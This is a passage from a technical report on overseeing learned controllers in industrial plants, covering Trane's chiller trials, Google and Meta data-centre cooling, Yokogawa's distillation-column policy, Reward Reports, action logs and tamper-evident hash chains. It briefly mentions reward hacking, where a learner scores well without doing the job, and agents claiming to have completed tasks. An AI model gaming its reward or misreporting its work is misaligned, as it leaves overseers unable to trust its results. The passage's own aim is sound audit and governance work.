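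Cleaning a heat exchanger has a similar effect, because a chiller's efficiency falls over months as scale and dirt build up and recovers at once after cleaning. The software that turned BCOOLER's outputs into equipment commands also changed several times during the trials. In the learner's data, all these events appear as a sudden change in how the plant responds, and only the maintenance staff or the programmers know the cause. It would make sense for a contract to require them to report calibrations, cleanings and software releases in advance, and to put the fallback controller in charge until the learned one has passed its tests on fresh data.

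### Taking control back, at Trane's sites and at Google

The plant ran on its old rules by default and ignored BCOOLER's recommendations until an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. The developers or the building-system provider could also stop it by hand, after which Trane had to flip the switch again. Luo and colleagues don't publish the tolerated amounts or how many times BCOOLER lost control, both of which an auditor would want to know.

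BCOOLER's algorithm grew out of a system that controlled cooling at several Google data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes that system. A 2016 version only made recommendations, which operators found too much work to carry out by hand. The 2018 version controlled the cooling directly, acting every five minutes on readings from thousands of sensors.

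Google published eight safeguards for the controller. The software estimates its uncertainty about each action and discards those with low confidence. The cloud system checks the remaining actions against limits set by operators, and the local control system at the data centre then checks them against its own limits. The cloud and the data centre communicate constantly. The system is continuously monitored for violations, and a violation triggers automatic failover to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes in the plant. Conventional rules serve as backup, and a human can override any action from the AI.

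This is still a good checklist for stopping a learned controller. The separate local check is its strongest item, because a fault in the learner's software does not affect it. The smooth transfer is also worth copying, because Luo and colleagues had to discard two hours of data after every change of controller. But all eight safeguards concern single actions or the moment of handover. They do not cover how a retrained model enters service, what the operator must record or who may widen the limits, although Gamble and Gao expected to widen the limits as the technology matured.

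Gamble and Gao also report that savings rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later, which they credit to the training set growing from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. Their baseline is the plant's performance before AI control, and they did not alternate days with and without it. The savings are also averaged over the previous twelve months, so part of the rise may come from older months dropping out of the average. The rise is therefore weaker evidence that learning in service increases savings than it first appears.

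It is not certain that this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* declines to count it until a public primary source rules out predictive control, while Luo and colleagues call the core algorithm similar to their own. The label matters little for a contract, because either way a model that learns from plant data picks the actions.

### What operators have put into service since

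The same survey describes the BCOOLER evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Most learned cooling controllers deployed at real sites since then have been trained away from the plant and installed as frozen policies.

Meta trained its controller in a physics-based simulator because a policy that learns online risks breaching service requirements and overheating the hall, according to its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). The training covered recorded conditions and others that had not yet occurred. In a pilot that began in 2021, the controller set the supply airflow directly and cut fan energy by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average. Meta has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres, according to its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). Most of its newest AI halls use liquid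 cooling, for which it reports no such results.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a cooling policy without a simulator in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Offline reinforcement learning fits a policy to existing records without trying any actions during training. The records covered 20 months in one server room of a commercial data centre in China and 15 months in another, all under conventional PID control. Such records contain few unusual actions, so a network may overrate the ones it has no data on, a problem BCOOLER's team also met. The method counters this by penalising departures from recorded actions and by using a thermal model whose structure follows the room's layout and the symmetry of physical laws under time reversal.

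The policy set fan speeds and valve openings on the air-cooling units every five minutes. The data centre's operator at first let it control only 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, then all of them. Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent for these units over 2,000 hours in 2024, with no breach of the 25 °C limit on the cold aisles, the corridors from which servers draw their air. The 21 per cent figure comes from comparing 24 hours in November with a day in May when the server load was similar. Two consecutive 14-day runs, one under each controller, give stronger evidence that the policy saved energy than of how much it saved. The policy also opened the cold-water valves slightly more, which could have increased the chillers' energy use, but before-and-after checks on pump frequency and water temperature found no noticeable change.

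For governance, the staged rollout is worth copying because it limits the harm from a bad policy while evidence builds up. The protection around the policy is harder to judge. Its temperature limit is a penalty in the reward, which discourages hot aisles but doesn't forbid them, and the system sends its commands straight to the cooling units. On a small test rig with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22 °C, two rival learning methods saved energy by letting the aisle get too warm, while Zhan and colleagues' method had no violations. Each command is also an average of the policy's last five outputs, so the equipment never receives exactly what the policy chose.

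Zhan and colleagues suggest collecting new data every few months and retraining. That schedule would leave time to test each version, which daily retraining does not. They chose their first models by evaluating them offline and inspecting their outputs before connecting them to the plant, and the same steps could apply to every later model.

A group from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba checks policies more thoroughly before use. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), candidate policies first run in a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with live sensor data, and experts then verify them. Savings on a real cooling system were at most 4.09 per cent. The paper also cites industry surveys in which the share of operators who trust AI to make decisions fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024, partly because they worried about new points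 of failure.

Reinforcement learning has also been tested in smaller buildings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes an agent that trained on a simplified building model and then ran a real building's cooling for two months. It controlled indoor temperature 68 per cent better than the best rule-based controller while using the same amount of energy. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports savings in a house of 20.9 per cent for reinforcement learning and 18.1 per cent for model predictive control. The 95 per cent intervals, 2.6 to 38.3 and 4.4 to 30.9, overlap almost entirely. The researchers also found it difficult to start the learner off safely.

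The closest successor to BCOOLER's daily refits is the building controller described in *From Data to Valves* (2026), which learns every night on a device in the building, without a simulator. It works inside a fixed safety envelope, and its nightly learning keeps new behaviour close to behaviour already in the data. Two of its features address problems from the Trane trials. A mathematical bound limits how much any single corrupt reading can affect its forecasts, and a separate model estimates what would have happened without the controller, which gives operators a baseline without alternating days. That baseline is itself a learned prediction, so a contract should not let it replace the occasional day under the old rules.

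Few studies of data-centre control include live tests. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies and found that 18 had tested only in simulation and 5 had reached physical hardware or a production site. One person classified them from abstracts, so the counts are approximate. Reported savings are also hard to compare. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published figures may be a poor guide to what an operator will achieve at its own site, and that the industry still cites Google's 2016 claim of savings of up to 40 per cent. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, note that critics faulted that claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility, and regard the 17.9 per cent cost reduction that Google engineers later achieved with model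 predictive control as much better documented.

Jadhav and Liu simulated a supercomputer's cooling with and without one kind of safeguard, limits on how fast pumps and temperatures could change. The best strategy saved 30.1 per cent of the energy without the limits and 27.8 per cent with them. This gives plant owners some reason to think that rate limits would not wipe out the benefit of a learned controller, although the simulated plant used a conventional optimiser and so could not show how a learning controller might fail.

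### The example plant

The example plant copies the Trane trials in all but one respect: the learned controller runs every day instead of every second day.

| Feature | Example plant |
| --- | --- |
| Decisions | one every 5 minutes, 288 a day |
| Inputs and outputs | 50 measurements, 12 control actions |
| Constraints on actions | 59, which software checks exactly |
| Constraints on measurements | 24, which the networks predict 15 minutes ahead with a margin of one standard deviation |
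| Exploration | 5 per cent of decisions, about 14 a day |
| Retraining | once a day on all data so far |
| Fallback controller | the plant's original rules |

Under this schedule each version makes 288 decisions before the next one replaces it. A version that breaks a limit in 1 per cent of its decisions will cause about three breaches that day. A version twice as bad will cause about six, but the first version can also cause six by chance. One day of plant data is therefore not enough to reliably distinguish a version from one that breaks the limit twice as often. The plant has to catch the worse version by testing it before it takes control, or by using metrics that combine evidence from many versions.

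## A distillation column run by a policy trained in simulation

Since January 2022, a learned policy has controlled two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker formed in April 2022, when the chemical company JSR sold its rubber business to ENEOS Corporation. Yokogawa, which builds control systems for process plants, supplied the policy. Unlike Trane's chiller controller, which was refitted every day, this policy was trained in a simulator and fixed before it went into service.

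### Two valves that nobody had managed to automate

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by distilling it to separate it from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady or product quality drops. The column is heated partly by free waste heat and partly by steam, which costs money, so operators tried to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the level steady. Rain and sudden changes in air temperature kept disturbing the column.

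They did this by adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article. The plant already had PID loops and model predictive control, but neither could handle these valves. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the company deliberately chose a task conventional control had not solved and left the working loops unchanged.

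That is a sensible way to choose a first application, but it means that no conventional controller can take over. When operators stop the policy, they go back to moving the valves by hand, and after four years some of them may be out of practice. Kansai Electric, a power company with the same worry about its own plants, says in *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook on industrial safety from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, that it now annotates its work manuals with the key judgements behind each step. A contract for a plant like this one should schedule regular hours of manual operation. These would add little work, since by the casebook's estimate automating the column would save about 70 person-days a year, or roughly a minute per adjustment.

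### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. Its main attraction is that it needs few trials. *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) explains how its predecessor, KDPP, works with few trials.

Each update seeks a new policy that earns more reward but stays close to the old one. The algorithm measures the distance between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π′(a|s) log[π′(a|s)/π(a|s)], where π is the old policy, π′ is the new one, and the sum runs over the possible actions a in state s. Suppose a policy chooses among five valve movements with equal probability. Raising one of them to 40 per cent and lowering the others to 15 per cent gives a divergence of about 0.10. Raising it to 100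 per cent gives 1.61, so the algorithm would make that change only for a much larger expected gain. This keeps a few misleading measurements from changing the policy drastically. The algorithm estimates the value of a new situation from similar earlier ones, using kernels, which are functions that score how similar two situations are. The factorial version also splits the policy into parts for different actuators, so that it need not score every combination of their movements.

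Takami and colleagues tested KDPP on a physical training rig with three water tanks. The policy had to hold the lowest tank at a level of 30 per cent by adjusting a valve that fed the highest one. Every two seconds it changed the valve's position by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 points, and its reward was 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|), which is 3 at the target and 0 when the tank is empty. After 30 trials of 200 steps each, about four hours in all, it brought the tank to a stable level in 82 seconds, compared with 208 seconds for a PID loop. The PID loop's average level was then closer to the target, however, at 29.96 per cent compared with the policy's 31.36.

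That result depended on reading the sensors four times in each two-second step. With one reading per step, the same algorithm never settled. A governance contract needs to list the sampling rate among the approved inputs and require a new approval if it changes, because an engineer could easily regard it as a detail of the data link.

Learning on the rig also required draining the tank before every trial. Operators can't do that with a working butadiene column, so Yokogawa moved the trials into a simulator.

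### From the simulator to the valves

The project began in August 2020. Yokogawa (2022) describes a simulator built from the plant's design information, while Control Global mentions actual plant data. For its current customers, Yokogawa generates the simulator from two years of process records, according to *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), an article by staff of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC. A simulator built from process records can inherit the bias that a control loop introduces into them.

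The team trained the policy on simulated data and tested it on a year of records from the real column, according to the *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) from a Japanese government body that coordinates safety at petroleum complexes. Testing on plant data gave the team a chance to catch errors in the simulator. But the records contain only the operators' valve movements, so the team could use them to judge whether a recommendation looked reasonable, but not to learn what the column would have done if someone had followed it.

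The reviewers checked whether the policy controlled the column stably and what it did during periods when the column had been in trouble. They also asked veteran operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. If engineers found its behaviour hard to explain, or could not see a clear energy benefit, the policy went back for more training.

For the next six months, operators read the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system, the computer network that runs the plant. At the usual pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, that is about 17,000 recommendations, made with real sensors in real weather. This stage is the best idea in the project, but operators filter out bad advice, so the column never goes through a long run of the policy's own decisions, in which one poor adjustment can lead to the next. The share of recommendations that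 operators rejected, and their reasons, would be strong evidence for an approval, but neither company has published them.

In January 2022 the policy began to move the valves itself. Rule-based limits constrained its outputs, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop it at any time. The companies had also planned how to respond if it malfunctioned. Keeping the limits outside the policy made sense, since hard constraints remain "a major challenge" for reinforcement learning in process control, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). Guidelines from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency also call for a mechanism that monitors and corrects an AI's output, a separate safety system and human involvement.

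The government's 2021 assessment covered the version in which an operator decided on every valve setting. Closing the loop removed that check. The assessment also covers a project by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, in which the system's outputs were to go straight to the plant. That system must indicate when the plant has left the range of conditions it was trained on, and the developers must limit how often it wrongly reports being inside that range. The requirements for the butadiene column include no such warning. Any frozen policy that controls equipment directly should have one, because it cannot learn to handle unfamiliar conditions.

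### What the companies measured

The first closed-loop test ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeovers and no off-specification product. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a manager recalls several phone calls during the test from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. He says they were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The calls make the record of no takeovers a little less impressive, since some operators were evidently close to stopping the policy and asked first. A contract should state that the operator on duty may stop the learned policy without asking anyone.

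Even a record of no takeovers in 840 hours, all of them in winter, supports only a modest conclusion. If takeovers happen at random at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/T. With T = 840, the test rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate higher than one takeover every 280 hours, or about 12 days.

The longer run is better evidence. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the policy kept the column stable for almost a year while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C, and that steam use and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions were 40 per cent lower than under manual control. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the policy. By 2026 it had been in routine service for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, and Sakura reported no model-related problems.

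All these figures come from the two companies or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. The claim that the policy kept the column on specification is easier to accept, because the plant had to ship the product. The 40 per cent figure is harder to interpret. Yokogawa's footnote compares it with the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level", which may be less than all the steam the column consumed, and neither company gives the amounts in tonnes or explains how it allowed for weather and production rate. Luo and colleagues alternated controllers from day to day on their chillers to account for such changes in conditions.

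### Whether the policy has changed since

As far as the public record goes, the policy has always been frozen while in service. Donepudi and colleagues describe four steps, in which Yokogawa collects past data, generates a simulator, trains a policy in it and installs the finished policy at the site. None of the companies' accounts describes the policy updating itself from the column's live data. Their language can still suggest a controller that learns continuously, since Donepudi and colleagues compare FKDPP to an engineer who is "constantly learning" and Yokogawa refers to a "self-learning AI control model".

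The policy has been replaced at least once. After the 35-day test the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance, and according to Yokogawa's account of the project, a new version "with even higher stability" started work in April 2022. Yokogawa had modified it using information on how the first version behaved in operation and ENEOS Materials' analyses of the data. This seems to conflict with Yokogawa's 2023 statement that the same model could remain in use after modifications to the plant during a shutdown, and with Donepudi and colleagues, who write that the controller resumed without retraining. Perhaps the first version could have continued and the companies installed a better one anyway. Either way, an outsider cannot tell which version produced which result, and an auditor would need a dated list of versions.

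The companies also do not explain who approved the April version or on what evidence. At most ten weeks passed between the end of the 35-day test and the end of April, and the plant was shut down for part of that time. If the new version drew on that test, operators cannot have spent another six months entering its recommendations by hand. A shorter review may well have been enough for a modified policy, but a change-control plan would have set the length in advance, for example by requiring two weeks of manual entry after a modification and the full six months after a change to the inputs or the reward.

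Plant staff were later working on a new version, and they said they could return to the current one if it did not work. Keeping the previous version ready is an easy and useful precaution, but it protects less after a shutdown in which engineers have modified the equipment, because the evidence for the old version was gathered before those changes.

Yokogawa now also sells the algorithm for small industrial controllers. It licenses learning and control separately. Learning is a cloud service that can learn from either a simulator or the actual machine, and Yokogawa warns customers that the service does not guarantee the best possible model. Separating the two helps governance because a policy can then change only when somebody installs a new one.

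### Several agents at a gas plant

Yokogawa has since installed FKDPP at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers run the acid gas removal unit. Such a unit typically washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with an amine solution, then uses steam to drive them out of the solution so the plant can reuse it. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade-press article, reports preliminary savings of 10 to 15 per cent in amine and steam, and about 5 per cent in power. These are also the companies' own figures, and the article does not give the baseline.

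The rollout followed a similar pattern. Yokogawa trained the agents in a detailed simulator and tested how they handled disturbances and operating limits. It then introduced them one subsection of the unit at a time and integrated them with the control system, leaving the interlocks intact. The article mentions no period in which operators entered the recommendations by hand.

Replacing one agent in a plant with several can invalidate the tests of its neighbours, a problem the butadiene column did not have. If one agent sends warmer amine to a section that another controls, the second agent's surroundings change even though its own policy is frozen. A contract for such a plant should treat the agents as one system for approval, or at least require a fresh test of every agent that receives flows from the one that changed.

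### What a frozen policy buys, and what it costs as the plant ages

Evidence about a frozen policy accumulates over time. If a single version had run the column for four years without a takeover, the same calculation would rule out a rate higher than about one takeover every 16 months. The example plant gets a new version every day, and a day without a takeover rules out only rates above one every eight hours. Evidence from earlier versions helps only if someone can show that the new version is similar enough to them.

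Freezing also makes the approval easy to check. Whenever the controller starts, software can compute the policy file's checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the checksum of the approved policy. If the policy is deterministic, an investigator can feed it the recorded measurements and reproduce any past decision. A frozen policy cannot drift in the way that Rohrs and colleagues demonstrated, or learn to exploit a faulty sensor, although it will still act on the sensor's wrong readings. Operators also get to know how the policy behaves. The staff at Yokkaichi stopped worrying about the unusual valve movements after a while, which would have been harder if the movements had changed every night.

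A frozen policy can become less efficient as equipment wears. Suppose dirt builds up in the exchanger that recovers waste heat. The policy measures the state of the column and keeps correcting the level, so the level may stay within its ±5 per cent operating band while the column uses more steam. If the saving fell from 40 per cent to 30, no level alarm would sound. A policy that kept learning might find better valve settings for the dirty exchanger, but a frozen one needs an audit metric for efficiency, such as steam per tonne of butadiene, adjusted for weather and feed. METI's casebook describes a similar arrangement, in which a separate system at the column measured the effect of the AI control and another monitored the state of the process. The companies have not published year-by-year results from the first system, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the original saving remains.

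The four years at Yokkaichi count against the strong form of the view held by Behdin and colleagues, who argue that deployed controllers should never stop learning and would expect a frozen policy to degrade. But the conditions were favourable, since the task involved only two valves, maintenance during shutdowns undid some of the wear, and people installed an improved policy when they had one. The case supports freezing the policy between planned replacements better than freezing it for good.

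A contract for a frozen policy therefore still needs a rule for when its approval expires. At this column the natural time is the scheduled shutdown, when engineers may alter the equipment and the policy is out of service anyway. Afterwards, operators could go back to entering its recommendations by hand for a week, which at one adjustment every 15 minutes would give 672 new comparisons between the policy and an experienced operator. Between shutdowns, the contract still needs a trip threshold on efficiency as well as on level. Crossing the efficiency threshold at Yokkaichi would return control of the valves to the operators, so the plant would want to set it at the point where the lost steam costs more than the operators' extra work.

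## Reward Reports, action logs and the record an auditor needs

An auditor at Yokkaichi could work from a short list of controller versions, but the example plant gets 365 a year. Its auditor needs a description of how the controller learns, written and revised by people, and a software-generated log of every decision.

### What a Reward Report contains

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposed a format for describing a learning system to regulators, standards bodies and civil society organisations. Later that year, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) provided a template, which lists questions in six sections: basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the institutions around the system, implementation, evaluation and maintenance.

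To document the objective, developers list the quantities in the reward and explain why they chose them and where the criteria came from. They also list oversight metrics, which someone has to monitor but the reward leaves out, and explain why each is left out. The example plant's reward counts only energy, so the number of pump starts would be an oversight metric, because starts wear out motors. Developers also describe known cases of reward hacking, in which a learner scores well without doing the job.

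In a Reward Report, the designers state which of the plant's dynamics the learner takes into account and which they treat as external drift. They explain how they measure each input and when the measurement is valid. They give the retraining interval and the reason for it, and say whether they filter, reweight or discard any data. Trane's project, for example, would have had to record its decision to discard the old controller's data.

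The template is based on three kinds of feedback. Control feedback is the ordinary loop from measurement to action. Behaviour feedback changes the policy, as the daily refit does on the example plant. Exogenous feedback occurs when the controller changes the world around it in ways the designers left out of the problem. For example, operators might lose practice at running a plant by hand.

The maintenance section sets how often developers revisit the report and which events force an earlier revision. Such an event might be a metric leaving its safe range, or a demand from a group with the right to call for an audit. A changelog records each update, its date and what prompted it.

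These are good questions, but a developer can fill in the template with vague answers to most of them. For example, "We monitor comfort" would pass as an oversight metric. The template also doesn't link the report to the running software. A contract should therefore require a number and a unit for every limit or metric, and each log entry should identify the edition of the report in force.

### Why a one-time description goes out of date

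The usual way to document a trained machine-learning model is a model card, a short statement of its intended use, test results and limitations. The example plant could issue a new card every day, but Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a series of cards would not be enough, because a card describes a model and leaves out why the designers chose the learning method, what they expected of it and what evidence would count against it. The interface can also stay the same while the model behind it changes, as on the example plant, where operators would see the same 12 settings on the screen every morning.

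A model card can also go with its model to a new user, but a Reward Report is specific to one deployment, so a second plant running the same algorithm needs its own.

People are unlikely to write a thoughtful changelog entry every day for a routine refit, so software can keep a version register with one row per refit, giving the date, the new policy's checksum and test score, and the records used and left out. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for research on AI agents, similarly preserves a manifest of what researchers dropped, so that others can replay their results. People would write changelog entries only for changes to the learning rule, the data sources, the reward or the limits.

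### Uptake and successors

Gilbert and colleagues published example Reward Reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing program MuZero, the recommendation data set MovieLens and a traffic-control project, but none for an industrial plant. They worked with Meta's designers on the BlenderBot 3 report, where the open questions included which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline and who could veto its operation. A plant's governance contract has to answer the same two questions about its controller.

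Reward Reports show few signs of use beyond the original group. Reward Reports' *Building Accountable and Transparent RL* announced a workshop for June 2022 where participants would try the format and suggest refinements. The Reward Reports website still describes the 2022 white paper as recent. Later papers on documentation, including *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), cite the proposal, but no regulator appears to have adopted it.

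Several later formats record some of the same information. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) records whom developers consulted, what that person said, which updates the developers considered, why they chose one and how it affected the metrics. This format would have suited the Trane trials, where engineers and facility managers kept renegotiating the limits. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) proposes an evidence card that also covers the policies developers rejected and the conditions under which the chosen one becomes unacceptable.

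Two unrelated formats share the name "policy card". In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a policy card describes a learned controller, including its training data, known limitations and rollback triggers. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file of rules for an AI agent, each of which allows an action, denies it or sends it to a person. A program rejects any file with missing or inconsistent entries. A plant contract could use such a file for its limits and a Reward Report for the reasons behind them. The program can confirm that a temperature limit exists, but an engineer has to judge whether it is the right one.

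### What the action log records

Bista also lists what a controller should log at every decision: the state, the proposed and executed actions, the reward, the cost, the uncertainty, the size of any safety correction, a risk score and the operating mode. The list omits the policy version, the random seed, the probability of the action and the limits in force, which a controller that changes daily should also log. The log below includes them.

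| Field | What it holds on the example plant | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | when the controller read the sensors | 1 |
| Measurements as received | the policy's inputs, uncorrected | 50 |
| Policy version | a number that points to the version register | 1 |
| Random seed | the starting value for the controller's random choices | 1 |
| Proposed action | what the policy requested | 12 |
| Predicted effects | average and spread of each forecast | 50 |
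| Probability of the action | how likely the policy was to choose it | 1 |
| Active limits | a number that points to the list of limits in force | 1 |
| Applied action | what the equipment received after any override | 12 |
| Outcome | the measured counterpart of each forecast | 25 |
| Operator intervention | a code for who stepped in and why | 1 |

The log must keep wrong readings as they were. If a technician later finds that a sensor was reading 2 degrees high, the correction belongs in a new entry, because the controller acted on the uncorrected number. The table assumes one set of readings per decision. Takami and colleagues' tank controller worked only with four sensor readings per step, so its log would need all four. If a policy carries a memory from one decision to the next, the log must include that memory too.

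An auditor can compare predictions with outcomes. If the forecast errors followed a normal distribution with the predicted spread, about 32 per cent of outcomes would fall more than one standard deviation from the forecast. If 60 per cent did, the networks would be far too confident, and the one-standard-deviation margin protecting the plant's limits would be too thin. The controller can run this check daily without waiting for a breach.

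The log's record of the applied action should come from the equipment side. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, which draws on language-model agents at a US X-ray laboratory, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) insist that an agent's statement that it has completed a task must not replace the execution record. The difference matters even without a fault, as with the averaged commands at Zhan and colleagues' data centre.

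The intervention field should have a code for when an operator considers stopping the policy but decides against it. This code would have applied to the phone calls during the Yokkaichi test. Logging should also continue while the fallback controller runs, since those entries provide the baseline.

### Size and replay

The measurements, the proposed action and one value for each forecast come to 50 + 12 + 25 = 87 numbers per decision. At 8 bytes each and 105,120 decisions a year, they take up about 73 MB a year. All 155 numbers in the table take up about 130 MB a year, so storage is no reason to leave a field out.

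However, an auditor may ask why the controller rejected a safer alternative, and answering requires the scores of the actions it did not choose. Each candidate has 12 action values and 25 forecasts. Logging those 37 numbers for all 100,000 candidates would take about 30 MB per decision and 3.1 TB a year. Logging the separate forecasts of all ten networks would take about 22 TB a year.

Recomputing the scores on request needs much less storage. The plant saves every policy version, and software loads the right one and reruns the search with the logged measurements, limits and seed. The seed is needed because a computer generates its "random" choices from a formula, and the same starting value produces the same choices. The networks have about 8 million weights, which take about 32 MB at 4 bytes each, so a year of daily versions needs about 12 GB. Each search has to finish within a minute in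 service, so similar hardware could replay a day's 288 decisions in under five hours.

Replay works only if the plant also keeps the software around the networks, including the code that lists the candidates and applies the limits. Even then, two processors may round the same calculation differently, which can reverse the order of two nearly equal candidates. The contract should therefore require regular tests. Each month, an auditor could ask the operator to reproduce 50 randomly chosen logged decisions. If all 50 match, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the mismatch rate is no higher than about 6 per cent. Bista lists incident replay among the evidence for the highest of six maturity levels, the auditable adaptive system.

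A controller that learns at every step would need 3.4 TB a year to save its 32 MB of weights after each decision, about as much as logging every candidate. It could instead save the weights once a day and recompute the updates in between from the log, but that requires the learning code to be as reproducible as the search.

### What recorded probabilities allow

With recorded probabilities, off-policy evaluation becomes usable for single decisions. The simplest version, importance weighting, gives each decision its own ratio instead of multiplying the ratios over a whole run:

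V̂ = (1/n) Σ [π(uᵢ|xᵢ) / b(uᵢ|xᵢ)] rᵢ

Here n is the number of logged decisions and rᵢ is the result of decision i. As before, π is the new policy's probability of taking the logged action and b is the old controller's. Actions that the old controller rarely tried get more weight to make up for their scarcity in the log. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased and that the weights depend only on the two policies' probabilities.

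Suppose a log covers 100 cool hours and 100 hot ones, and the controller chose between settings A and B. It picked B with probability 0.8 in cool hours and 0.2 in hot ones.

| Setting | Cool hours | Hot hours | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 at 200 kW | 80 at 400 kW | 360 kW | 300 kW |
| B | 80 at 210 kW | 20 at 410 kW | 250 kW | 310 kW |

The plain averages make B look 110 kW better only because the controller used it mostly in cool weather. The weighted estimate for a policy that always chooses B is (80 × 210/0.8 + 20 × 410/0.2)/200 = 310 kW. The same calculation gives 300 kW for A, which is the correct ranking because A uses 10 kW less than B in both kinds of weather.

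The method is much weaker on the example plant. If exploration chose evenly among all 100,000 candidates, each would have a one in two million chance of being chosen. Where a new version differed from the old one, its choice would almost never match the log and so would earn no credit, while a rare match would be weighted by two million. Exploring among a shortlist of ten would raise the probability to one in 200. A month's log would then contain about 43 matches even if the new version differed at every decision, as long as its choices were always on the shortlist.

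*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* covers how to choose these probabilities to make the estimate as accurate as possible. It deals with recommendation systems, where a bad choice wastes a user's time. A plant can use this approach only for actions already found to be within its limits.

Estimating the result of a whole day is even harder, because the ratios multiply. If the new version is the old one with exploration switched off, only days on which the old controller never explored count. With a 5 per cent chance of exploring at each of 288 decisions, that is about one day in 2.6 million. Over three decisions, or 15 minutes, about 86 per cent of the log remains usable. The method can therefore compare the immediate effects of two similar versions, but it will miss compressor wear or a slow rise in building temperature.

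It also assumes that nothing missing from the log influenced both the action and the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that this kind of assumption fails routinely in practice. It fails, for example, when an operator overrides the policy because a pump sounds wrong, since the noise affects the choice and predicts trouble. An analyst can find these decisions using the intervention field, but leaving them out makes the policy look better than it was, because overrides often happen when the policy is performing worst.

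### Making the log tamper-evident

After an accident, the company that holds the log may have a reason to change it. Software can make changes detectable with a hash chain. A hash function turns any data into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same code. Each entry's code covers the entry and the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces before hashing them. Changing one temperature from March changes that entry's code and every later one. Deleting an entry also changes every later code.

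The chain alone does not stop a company from changing the entry and recomputing every later code. The plant therefore has to send the latest code regularly to somebody outside the company, such as an insurer or a regulator. A common hash function produces 32-byte codes, so sending one a day adds up to about 12 KB a year. The codes reveal nothing about the plant. The company could still rewrite entries made since the last code was sent. Sending a code every hour, and immediately after any trip, would shorten that period.

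A hash chain protects a log entry only after it is written, so the logger should run outside the learned controller, where a fault in the policy or its retraining code cannot affect the record. Even a separate oversight layer had a runtime detection rate of only 61.3 per cent in the simulated trials of *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, so auditors would have to find the remaining problems in the log.

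Mavračić leaves cryptographic checks to future work, but the program usefully rejects any card that would let logs expire before the next scheduled review. It accepts retention periods as short as one day, so the contract still has to set a sensible one. An adaptive controller's logs should last at least until the next re-certification, when assessors need to see how much the policy has changed since the last one. The EU's AI Act also sets a legal minimum retention period for high-risk systems.

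### What a log cannot show

Suppose version 143 sets the chilled water one degree warmer than version 142 when given the same 50 measurements. Replay shows the size of the change and the day it happened, but not the reason, which might be the previous day's data, a software release or the random starting weights of the new networks.

To narrow this down away from the plant, engineers can refit version 143 several times on the same data with different seeds. If the extra degree appears in only some of the refits, it was partly due to chance. If it appears in all of them, they can leave out a day of data, or restore the old software, and see whether it disappears. These tests can show what the change depends on, but someone who knows the plant has to judge whether warmer water was a good idea. If a person changed the reward or removed some training data, only the changelog gives the reason.

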